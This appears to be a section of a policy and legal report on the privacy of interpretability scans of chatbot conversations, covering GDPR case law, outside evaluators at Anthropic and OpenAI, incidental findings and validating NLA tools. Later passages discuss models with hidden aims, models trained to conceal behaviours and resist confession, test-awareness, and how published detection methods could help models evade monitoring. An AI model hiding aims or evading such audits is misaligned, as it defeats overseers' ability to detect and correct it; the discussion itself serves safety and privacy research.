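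The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets its definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's. The Court's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), summarises three conclusions:

- Personal opinions relate to the people who express them, so an authority need not also examine their purpose or effects.
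- Data that carry a code instead of a name are not personal data for everyone in all cases. They may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people and not for one that can't.
- The duty to tell people who may receive their data applies when the controller collects the data. Whether the recipient can identify anyone makes no difference to this duty.

The full judgment, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, treats such data as anonymous in Deloitte's hands only if Deloitte can neither undo the protective measures nor identify people in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other information. The Court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether Deloitte met these conditions.

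For interpretability tools, the ruling suggests that the same conversation can have a different legal status for each organisation that handles it. The table covers the case where the auditor has no account details or other records about the users.

| Who holds what | How they might identify the user | Probable status for them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, with activations and user accounts | Account details | Personal data |
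| An auditor with the weights and activations from every position | Names and other clues in the recovered text | Personal data if the text contains such clues |
| An auditor with one activation per conversation | The topic and some of the wording | Depends on how distinctive the conversation is |
| An auditor with one probe score per conversation | Almost nothing | Probably not personal data |

An auditor with a full set of activations would struggle to argue that identification takes disproportionate effort. Inversion can be quick, as SIPIT showed, and users often type their own names or e-mail addresses. A developer could forbid inversion in the auditor's contract, but it isn't clear that this would be enough, because the Court's example of an insignificant risk is identification that the law prohibits or that is impossible in practice.

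Data that are anonymous for one holder can also become personal again. If the auditor passes activations to a company that can identify the users, then under the Court's reasoning they are personal data for that transfer and for whatever the company does with them. The developer also has to tell users in advance that an auditor may receive their data, even if the auditor could never identify them.

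### Whether an inferred trait is sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain kinds of data, including data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age, gender and social class are not on the list, so data about many of the traits researchers have studied with probes is personal but not sensitive in this legal sense.

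In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice decided in 2022 that data can be sensitive because of what someone could infer from them. Lithuanian law required people in certain publicly funded posts to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. A declaration could name the person's spouse or partner, and readers could often deduce sexual orientation from the name, even though the declaration did not state it. The Court held that Article 9 covered such publication.

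This affects verbalizers. If a user mentions her wife and a verbalizer's description calls her a lesbian, the description contains sensitive data even though she never used the word. It would be no defence that the tool had only inferred this from ordinary facts.

The ruling's effect on raw activations is harder to determine. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes showed that a last name alone can suggest a person's race. If Article 9 covered all data from which someone could infer a sensitive trait, it might cover every list of customers' names. A court could avoid this by requiring that someone actually draw the inference, or that the inference be reasonably certain. The boundary is unclear for now, but a company that stores activations without reading traits from them has a better argument that Article 9 does not apply than one that stores written descriptions.

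Another ruling, in a 2023 case about Meta, makes that argument riskier. As the EDPB notes, the Court held that the prohibition applies to a whole set of data collected together if the set contains at least one sensitive item, the collector can't separate the items at the time of collection, and no exception covers them. An activation from a message about an illness seems to fit this description, because nobody can simply remove the part that represents the illness.

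Article 9 applies to an inference even if it is wrong, such as a false report that a person has cancer. In the same Meta case, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In a 2024 case about online pharmacies, it also accepted that an order can be health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

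A user who discovers a false reading can therefore rely on Article 9 and also ask the company to correct or delete it. The company might reply that its record is accurate because it lists cancer only as the tool's reading. That wording is better than stating the illness as fact, but the GDPR still applies to the record because the Court treats opinions and assessments about a person as personal data.

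### A deception scan that also reports an illness

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot deceives users. It runs a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on 10,000 real conversations and searches the resulting descriptions of the model's activations for signs of deception. One description mentions that the user has multiple sclerosis. The company didn't want this information, and the model was not deceiving the user. The GDPR has no general exception for safety work, so calling the scan a safety audit doesn't make it lawful.

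**Purpose limitation** requires the company to collect data for specified purposes and not use them later in an incompatible way. The user described the illness to get an answer. If the privacy notice doesn't cover safety testing, the company must show that the audit is compatible with that original purpose. It must consider how closely the purposes are linked, what users would expect, how sensitive the data are, how the audit could affect users and what safeguards it has. A stated purpose such as "to find out whether the model deceives users" is specific enough to assess, but "to understand the model" probably isn't. Even if the audit is compatible, the company can't then use information about the illness for advertising.

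**Data minimisation** limits the company to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. The company should first check whether simulated conversations would answer its question, because the EDPB treats personal data as necessary only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be effective. If it needs real conversations, a deception probe that returns one score reveals far less than 50 free-text descriptions per conversation. A probe finds only the kinds of deception it was trained to detect, which may justify using an NLA but doesn't justify showing every description to staff. Software could search the descriptions, pass on only those that mention deception, and delete the rest.

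**Accuracy** requires reasonable steps to correct or erase false personal data. NLAs often get details wrong, so the user may have a different illness from the one described or may have been asking about a relative. Checking the transcript would expose more of the conversation to correct a detail the audit doesn't need, so it is safer and easier for the company to delete the description.

**Legitimate interest** is the legal basis that a company would most likely use if it had not asked for consent. The EDPB sets out a test with three steps:

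1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Detecting deception should qualify, since the Board gives better threat detection as an example of an interest that may be legitimate.
2. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same result. A broad scan is most likely to fail here, for the reasons given under data minimisation.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Relevant factors include the nature of the data and whether users could reasonably expect the scan. Extra safeguards can help the company, but those that the GDPR already requires don't count as extra.

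Users also have a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interest, so the company needs a way to leave their conversations out of the scan.

A legitimate interest isn't enough to process data about the illness. The company would also need one of the exceptions to the prohibition in Article 9, such as explicit consent. Agreeing to let a company train on one's conversations, as users in Anthropic's published scans had done, is not necessarily explicit consent to a scan that may reveal an illness. If the user was writing about her mother's multiple sclerosis, the user's consent would not cover her mother.

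A company might object that a strict reading of Article 9 goes too far, because it would also make the chatbot difficult to run lawfully. The chatbot already processed the illness when it answered the user. Courts may avoid that result by interpreting the article more loosely for services that people choose to tell about their health. But that looser interpretation might not cover the audit, since the user asked only for an answer and not for a scan.

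Under current law, the company has a fairly good case for running a deception probe on real conversations and keeping only the scores, but a poor one for letting staff read free-form descriptions of those conversations without explicit consent. Either way, it would probably have to complete a written data protection impact assessment before it starts, because the GDPR requires one for processing that is likely to create a high risk. If software closed a user's account based only on a scan, the rules on automated decisions in Article 22 could also apply.

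An agreed change to the EU's AI Act may soon give bias audits firmer legal support. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes how the change extends an existing permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias. The permission would cover more AI systems and the companies that use them, but only where the data are strictly necessary. An auditor could therefore have clearer legal grounds for checking how a model represents ethnicity than for recording an illness during a search for deception.

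### What the Digital Omnibus could change

The law may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would have changed the definition of personal data so that information would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. This resembles the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, but putting it in the definition would have made it easier for auditors without account details to argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

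The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymisation, the practice of replacing names with codes. As of late October, the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations between the institutions could begin, so the current definition still applies.

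According to the Council of the EU, a proposed Article 29a would move the GDPR's test for identification, "means reasonably likely to be used", from the introductory text into the binding provisions. It would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on pseudonymisation. According to Barczentewicz, the May draft gave the Board 12 months and extended the task to anonymisation. If the Board chooses to address the question, its opinion could be the first to settle whether an auditor who holds activations without names is handling personal data.

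The May draft also contained a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets incidentally. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data, and they would have to erase any they identified. If erasure was impossible or would take disproportionate effort, for example because a model had memorised the data, they would have to protect the data against further inference or disclosure. A scan that found a real person's illness in a model's weights could create new duties for the developer.

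The exception expressly excluded data from prompts that users type after a model's release, so it would not help the company that scanned for deception. White reports that the October position still includes provisions on sensitive data in AI training. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), criticised member states for "creating massive loopholes for AI".

### Inferences under California law

The California Consumer Privacy Act is more explicit about inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them internally.

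California law also differs from the Hamburg authority's position on weights. Since 2025, it has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information". This rules out the argument that a model can never contain personal information, though it doesn't make every model personal information.

The law gives more weight to a business's purpose than the GDPR does. Consumers can limit some uses of their sensitive information, unless the business collects or processes it without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. A company that was looking for deception and came across a user's multiple sclerosis could rely on that exception and argue that it had not created a profile. If it kept the description and linked it to the user's account, both arguments would be much weaker.

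## Who may run scans and what happens to incidental findings

Within the limits of data protection law, developers decide who may run a scan and what an analyst should do with a finding nobody was looking for. Their own researchers have done most of the published scanning of commercial models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began bringing outside evaluators into their offices.

### Whether consent to training covers a scan

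When Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to scan ordinary conversations from Claude.ai, it chose users who had opted in to training. That is more careful than scanning everyone, but those users agreed to something different. Training adjusts a model's weights without anyone having to write about the users, whereas an NLA produces sentences that may state a trait the user deliberately left out.

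Anthropic could reply that people who allow training expect the company to study and improve its models with their conversations. The scan fits that purpose because it measured how often Claude suspected a test in ordinary use, and Anthropic published only an overall rate. An automated grader read the descriptions and the researchers needed only its totals, so consent to training plausibly covers scans of this kind. It probably does not cover people reading inferred traits, which could happen if a researcher opened the descriptions to see why the grader flagged a conversation. Someone who agreed to training would probably be surprised that an employee had read a guess about their occupation or first language.

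A developer could ask for separate permission to use tools that infer things users did not write. Some users would refuse, and they might differ from those who agreed. Any difference would matter little for a rough estimate of how often a model classifies a conversation as a likely test, but it could distort a study of how the model treats a minority group whose members have more reason to refuse.

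For now, the cost of running NLAs limits how many people they affect. Anthropic says that NLAs are too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, but it is working on cheaper versions.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work with Anthropic's equipment and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into them.

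A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors, each with its own assignment: METR, Transluce, the safety research group Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

| Evaluator and host | What its staff may examine | Conditions on publishing |
|---|---|---|
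| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of the risk assessment teams | No veto, but redactions in set categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Outputs of model checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact and request a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
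| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

These arrangements differ clearly from earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

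Goodfire's assignment almost certainly involves activations, since its researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals. The other assignments at OpenAI mostly concern outputs and records. Permission to sample a checkpoint, for example, gives access to the text it generates but not its weights. Anthropic defines METR's access by comparison with its own risk teams, so METR's access to activations depends on what those teams can see.

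Neither company has announced general access to users' conversations, but evaluators may come across them, because Apollo Research can see relevant training data and a developer may have trained on what users wrote. Apollo Research will also look for misconduct by models during internal use, and records of that use can reveal what OpenAI's employees were working on. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for access, payment, staff selection, disputes and redaction, but no procedure for handling personal information that Transluce's staff find in a transcript. Redaction can keep such information out of the final report, but not from the evaluator who read the transcript.

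Most public criticism has been that OpenAI's evaluators see too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but finds it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

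Wider access for evaluators need not greatly reduce users' privacy. An evaluator could learn a lot about how a company handles risk from conversations with engineers and internal messages, which contain little about users. A developer could give access to these while still restricting activations from real user conversations to automated scans.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Withheld evidence can change an evaluator's judgement. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version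 could have reached the same conclusion about the risk but trusted the monitoring too much.

The problem was larger in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Another expert could plausibly have interpreted much of that evidence differently.

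When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report, saying the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Results from interpretability tools will raise the same difficulty, and developers will also need to keep some of them secret to protect users. A description that quotes a user is often the best evidence for a claim about the model, but developers should not publish it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction protects a user or the company. METR's assessment reduces this problem with a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and give its complete findings to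 the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Developers could also give the reason for each redaction, so that readers know how much of the missing evidence concerned users.

### Rules from medicine

Doctors and medical researchers have long had to decide what to do with findings they did not seek. In its 2013 report *Anticipate and Communicate*, the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues divided these incidental findings into those that a test is known to produce and those that nobody could have foreseen. For instance, a genetic study of a family may show that a man is not a child's biological father. Researchers know this can happen, so they can decide how to handle it and tell participants the plan beforehand.

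By this standard, many incidental findings from NLAs are now foreseeable. A developer who runs an NLA on real conversations can't treat a description of a user's gender or occupation as a surprise.

Genetics also offers an example of a fixed list. In 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genes for any medical reason also check 56 genes linked to serious conditions that doctors can often prevent or treat. By 2025, the list had grown to 84 genes. Laboratories report only variants that are known or likely to cause disease. About 2% to 4% of people have a reportable variant, depending on the population and the version of the list. When a research laboratory finds one, good practice is to have a clinical laboratory confirm it before anyone tells the participant.

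The College first recommended reporting these results whatever the patient wanted. Critics objected that people have a right not to know about their genetic risks, and in 2014 the College changed its advice so that patients could decline the extra analysis. Patients make this choice before the test, because asking afterwards whether they want to hear about a finding would reveal that it exists.

A 2009 review in the *British Medical Journal* found about one incidental abnormality for every 37 apparently healthy people who had brain scans. The rate depends heavily on how closely someone examines the scans. In 2017, Lorna Gibson and colleagues compared two ways of checking brain, heart and body scans from the first 1,000 people in the imaging study of UK Biobank, a large research project. In one, the staff who took the scans flagged anything worrying for a radiologist to check. In the other,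 radiologists examined every image.

| Procedure | People with a potentially serious finding | Serious in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Staff flag, radiologist checks | 18 | 5 |
| Radiologists examine everything | 179 | 21 |

The closer search found 16 more people with serious conditions, but it also raised the number of false alarms from 13 to 158. Almost everyone with a flagged finding had further medical assessment, and some had invasive procedures for something harmless. A developer deciding whether to read 50 NLA descriptions per conversation instead of one probe score faces a similar tradeoff, but has no comparable figures on how often the extra findings are true or useful.

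### Differences between a patient and a user

An analyst examining a model's activations may not know who wrote the conversation, whereas a hospital knows whose scan it is reading. Identifying the user to report a finding would itself invade their privacy, so for most incidental findings, it is better to leave the user unidentified than to tell them.

Patients and research participants can also say beforehand what they want to know. Many users never joined a study, and people who appear only in a user's message or in the training data had no chance to agree or refuse. A right not to know does little for these people, who have a stronger interest in nobody recording the finding.

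In medicine, a second test can show whether a shadow on a brain scan is a tumour, but an analyst can confirm a user's illness only by intruding further on their privacy, which is pointless if the NLA's output was false. A patient can also usually act on a confirmed result, for example by starting treatment, but a user gains little from learning that a tool classified them as, say, working class.

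The practice most worth copying from genetics is deciding before the scan which findings to act on. A developer can list those findings, name the person who confirms each kind, and delete all other findings about people. The list should be much shorter than the one used in genetics, since few findings from scanning a model would help the person concerned.

### A user who appears suicidal

A danger to someone's life belongs on any such list, and it is a foreseeable finding. Researchers investigating why Claude Opus 4.6 mistook a user for a Russian speaker had to read a conversation that involved suicide and self-harm.

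An NLA description is too weak a basis for action. It may correctly identify suicide as a theme when the user is writing a novel or worrying about a friend. Suicidal intent is also rare enough that most flags would be false. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a detector that caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would be right for only 12% of the users it flagged.

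The analyst should pass the conversation's identifier to the team that already handles users in crisis, and someone with suitable training should read the conversation. This is one of the few cases where the further intrusion is justified. An outside evaluator should alert the developer and not try to identify the user. If the concern is real, the response can start with support, such as offering crisis services in the chat. It would be reckless to involve the police based on an NLA description alone.

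Researchers often scan conversations weeks or months later, when the user may have recovered or may be in greater danger. The signs OpenAI counted were explicit, so a system that reads the text during the conversation could detect them while help is still useful. A developer should not rely on interpretability research to find these users in time.

### A private address from the training data

If an NLA description contains a private person's name and home address, an analyst who looks up the address may find a stranger's home, because the NLA may have invented the address. A web search would also send the name and address to another company.

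Someone with access to the training data should search it for the address. An outside evaluator without access can ask the developer to do this. If the search finds nothing, the developer should delete the description and contact no one, because a letter about a false finding would only alarm whoever lives there.

If the address is in the data, the developer should remove it from future training sets and test whether the model reveals it in response to ordinary questions. Deleting the training document doesn't change the existing weights, so the developer may also need to filter the model's answers. Records of this work should give the document's location instead of the address, to avoid creating new copies of the address.

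Legal duties aside, it is harder to decide whether to tell the person. If only a specialised tool can extract the address, a warning may cause worry without giving the person anything useful to do. If ordinary users can get it from the model, the person may need to take precautions and should hear about it. In either case, an evaluator's published report should not include the address, and a developer who uses its power to redact the address is protecting that person rather than itself.

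### A hidden aim in the model

An audit may look for signs that a model has a hidden aim, or a scan for something else may turn them up. Reporting these signs usually doesn't threaten anyone's privacy, and many people could have an interest in knowing about them, so the case for reporting them is much stronger than for the other two findings. They still need to be confirmed, because a false report could delay a useful model or send researchers after a fault that doesn't exist.

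Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer one way to test whether something in an NLA description affects behaviour. The analyst edits the description and runs both versions through the reconstructor, the half of the NLA that turns text back into an activation. The difference between the two results gives a direction:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

The analyst then adds this direction to the model's own activation h, with α setting the strength:

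h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbits in the description to mice, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The method worked only about half the time, so a failed attempt doesn't rule out a hidden aim. For a dangerous aim, an analyst would want further evidence, such as results from varied prompts or the training data.

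Evaluators should tell the developer's safety team about a credible finding before they finish confirming it, because the model may already be in use inside the company. They also need a way to raise concerns above that team. Under Transluce's agreement, staff can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

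Public disclosure is less certain. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, so if its staff found a hidden aim in one, the committee would learn of it but the public might not. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. But if the evidence for a finding came from a conversation with an employee, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so.

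Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full account of how a tool detected the aim could end up in training data and help later models avoid detection, and it might expose the developer's methods to competitors. Neither reason justifies hiding that the aim exists or how serious it is. A developer can disclose both promptly and publish the technical account after it has dealt with the fault.

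## Whether broad scans should be restricted until validated

A developer can control who runs a broad scan and who sees the findings without knowing how often those findings are true. It could also refuse to run such scans until someone has validated them by showing how often their reports are right for a particular use. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for this kind of restriction. The LessWrong post *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* comes closest. It argues that people should trust a tool only as far as they have validated it, and that the highest-stakes uses of interpretability have no known answers to compare results with. But the post is about how much to believe natural language autoencoders (NLAs), not who may run them, and it accepts that they seem to have many valid uses.

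The case for restriction therefore has no named advocate, but it is a serious one.

### Restriction first

A company can measure a probe's false-alarm rate on labelled examples and decide whether the rate is acceptable before using the probe on anyone. Nobody has measured an error rate for most of the claims an NLA can produce about a model's beliefs. The company also doesn't know what the scan will turn up, so it can't judge whether the likely harm is proportionate to the benefit.

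Disclosure is also hard to undo. A company can delete a description that mentions a user's pregnancy, but the analyst who read it will still know. Users bear this risk while the developer gets most of the benefit. A restriction would also give the developer a reason to pay for validation, which it has little reason to do if it can already use the tool freely.

Some interpretability researchers acknowledge these risks. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) lists misplaced confidence in safety tools and exposure of private training data among the possible harms of its approach. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) warns that "explanation theater" could undermine audits.

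Delaying broad scans until they are validated might also mean losing less than it seems. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help to explain a model's behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviours, such as coding mistakes, and edited the prompts to see which changes made each one more or less common. In one case, the model stopped misstating a function's range when the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. They then showed an AI agent the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions over reading the transcript alone.

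Postponing broad scans would lose little if this held for audits in general, but most of the behaviours were simple, and anyone could have found the answer by running the edited prompt. The researchers still value these tools for questions that running a prompt can't settle, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something.

### Open use

The best argument for using broad tools now is that they can find things nobody thought to ask about. A developer that had waited for a validated NLA might never have learned why Claude Opus 4.6 assumed a user spoke Russian. Narrower tools are no substitute because, as Anthropic says of activation oracles, they won't answer questions that researchers don't know to ask.

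In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not admit to it, then had an AI agent investigate each model. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of this model, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. With an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8 runs. With a tool that generated many varied prompts without reading activations, it succeeded in 15, so the broad scan helped but wasn't necessary.

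Waiting for validation also has risks. Developers replace their models every few months, so a validation that takes a year may cover a model that few people still use. If nobody detects a model's dangerous objective, the harm could be at least as hard to reverse as a disclosure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that understanding a model's internals can help companies assess its risks and meet their duty under the EU's AI Act to evaluate models.

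Errors also matter less when researchers use a scan only to decide what to check next. After NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out an answer before calling a rigged code tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly individual SAE features influence a particular output. The graphs also showed that the model had computed the answer in advance, and that it relied on that answer more than on the tool's result. A false lead would have wasted some of the researchers' time but harmed nobody.

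These are good reasons to scan models, but they don't show that the text must come from users.

### Restriction by data and consequence

A developer could instead scan synthetic text freely, follow tighter rules for users' conversations, and require corroboration before anyone acts on a finding. This is the most convincing of the three positions. There is little reason to forbid scans of synthetic text, since a false description of a simulated user harms no one, but describing a real user can do harm even if the description is true. This approach also lets researchers improve the tools while user data stays restricted.

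Synthetic text doesn't remove every privacy risk, because a description may contain a real person's details that the model or the verbalizer learned in training. Simulated conversations may also fail to reveal faults that occur only with real users, especially if the model recognises them as tests. Some scans of real conversations are therefore necessary, and the rules should allow them under stated conditions.

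### Validating a tool by running it

Banning all broad scans until they are validated would make validation impossible, because it requires running them. A probe has only one property to test, but an NLA can describe almost anything, so researchers have to test it on cases where they already know part of the answer. They can do most of this testing without user conversations.

Tools can be tested on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour, because their makers know what the behaviour is. The results depend heavily on the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models a behaviour through documents that described it and others through example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged across tools, an agent looking for the behaviour found it in 51.3% of runs with the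 easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% with the hardest.

Tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points, partly because noisy output can send an agent after false leads. A developer who tested only the easiest models would have approved tools that make some audits worse.

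A run in these tests also counted as a success if any of the agent's ten predictions was right. That lenient standard suits a search for a fault, since engineers can check ten leads, but if the predictions were about a person, nine false ones would be a serious failure.

Researchers can measure false alarms more directly by constructing the input. Bazzani and Mossing gave the open model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were missing information needed to complete them. They kept the cases in which the model reliably invented the information without admitting it, and checked whether NLA descriptions indicated the invention. On transcripts with no invention, about 1% of descriptions wrongly indicated one. This is an error rate for a claim about what a model represents, but it covers only one kind of claim and one small model.

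Even 1% is high for an analyst who reads 50 descriptions of each conversation, and showing that a rate is much lower takes a large test. When a tool raises no false alarms in n clean cases, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 clean cases without a single false alarm.

Any such test also needs the text-only comparison that Li and colleagues used, and claims about what a model has learned need a comparison with randomised networks.

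### Testing claims about a model's suspicions

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects that it is being tested, so no labelled examples exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious and checked whether the NLA readings followed. They did this in three ways:

- **Evaluation against deployment.** They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. The readings were generally higher on the evaluations.
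- **Steering.** They took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that did not. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.
- **Realism edits.** They had Claude rewrite the user prompts in 11 evaluations to look more natural. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

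Together, these results are good evidence that the readings tend to rise when the model has more reason to suspect a test. As the researchers say, the results are not evidence that the readings are calibrated. If a calibrated tool put the chance of suspicion at 20% in each of many conversations, the model would be suspicious in about 20% of them. A thermometer with no numbers on it would pass all three tests, because its column rises when the room gets warmer, but a doctor could not use it to tell whether a patient has a fever.

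The steering result is also weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the activations, then used the NLA to describe them. Any tool that can read that direction should mention tests more often, whether or not the direction corresponds to suspicion in ordinary use. The realism edits avoid this problem but also change the wording, so the NLA could be responding to text that looks like a test.

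The researchers based their approximate noise level on ordinary use, where the NLA flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, or 4%. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation on which the NLA flags 6% of transcripts may not differ from ordinary coding.

### Whether a result carries over

A tool validated on one model may fail on a closely related one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's public NLAs for four open models to fine-tuned versions of those models. Most of the fine-tuned models had learned to keep a word secret. The researchers used the fraction of variance explained to measure how well the NLAs reconstructed the activations.

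For the three smaller models, light fine-tuning left the NLA's reconstruction score about the same or improved it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the score fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the secret, which are the ones an auditor would care about. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model with much more training on code. An unchanged score also doesn't prove that the descriptions are still true.

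The layer an NLA reads also affects what it reveals. Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B named some secret words more reliably when it read earlier layers. With longer training, their NLAs also got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. A developer who updates an NLA therefore can't assume that an earlier test still applies.

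A tool can be less accurate for one group of users than for another even if it extracts the available information equally well from both. Garg showed this with a small model trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. A probe explained 64% of the variation in one quantity on familiar data but only 40% on data of a different kind. It recovered about the same share of what the data could reveal beyond a simple baseline (78% and 82%), so its accuracy fell because the second set of data contained less information. Similarly, a probe for age that works well on people who chat about their lives may be much less accurate for people who only ask for help with spreadsheets.

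### Accuracy and permission

A tool can pass every accuracy test and still be one that a company should not run on its users. For example, the NLAs of Bazzani and Mossing score higher when they reveal an author's age group or native language. The researchers removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer, so a high score, which an auditor would count as a success, means the tool has disclosed something the author did not say.

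Improving a tool can also expose more of the wording. When the same researchers gave an NLA activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one, its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, up from 2.8.

Validation reduces the harm from false statements but increases the harm from true ones, because people have more reason to believe them. Whether a company may run a scan depends on what users agreed to, how sensitive the information is and whether a narrower tool would do, none of which an accuracy test measures. Using an unvalidated tool can also be acceptable if volunteers agree to let researchers try it on their conversations and nobody acts on the results.

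Validating a claim about a model doesn't validate a claim about a person. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) studies models used to identify employees who may be a danger to their employer, using mostly simulated data. The researchers worried that readers could treat an audit of such a model as evidence for allegations against workers, so they separated claims about how the model works from claims about people.

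### Enforcing a restriction

It is too late to restrict the tools themselves. Anthropic's NLAs for open models are already public, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Anyone can also try them on the website Neuronpedia. Blasi Núñez and colleagues, at a Danish university, did their study without access to Anthropic's systems.

A rule can still cover whoever controls the conversations, which would be more useful than covering whoever made the tool. Only the developer of a closed model normally has its activations, and only the company that runs a chatbot has its users' conversations. The hardest case is a company that runs an open model for its own customers. It has their conversations, can compute the activations and can download a finished NLA, so it can scan all of their conversations without asking the tool's publisher.

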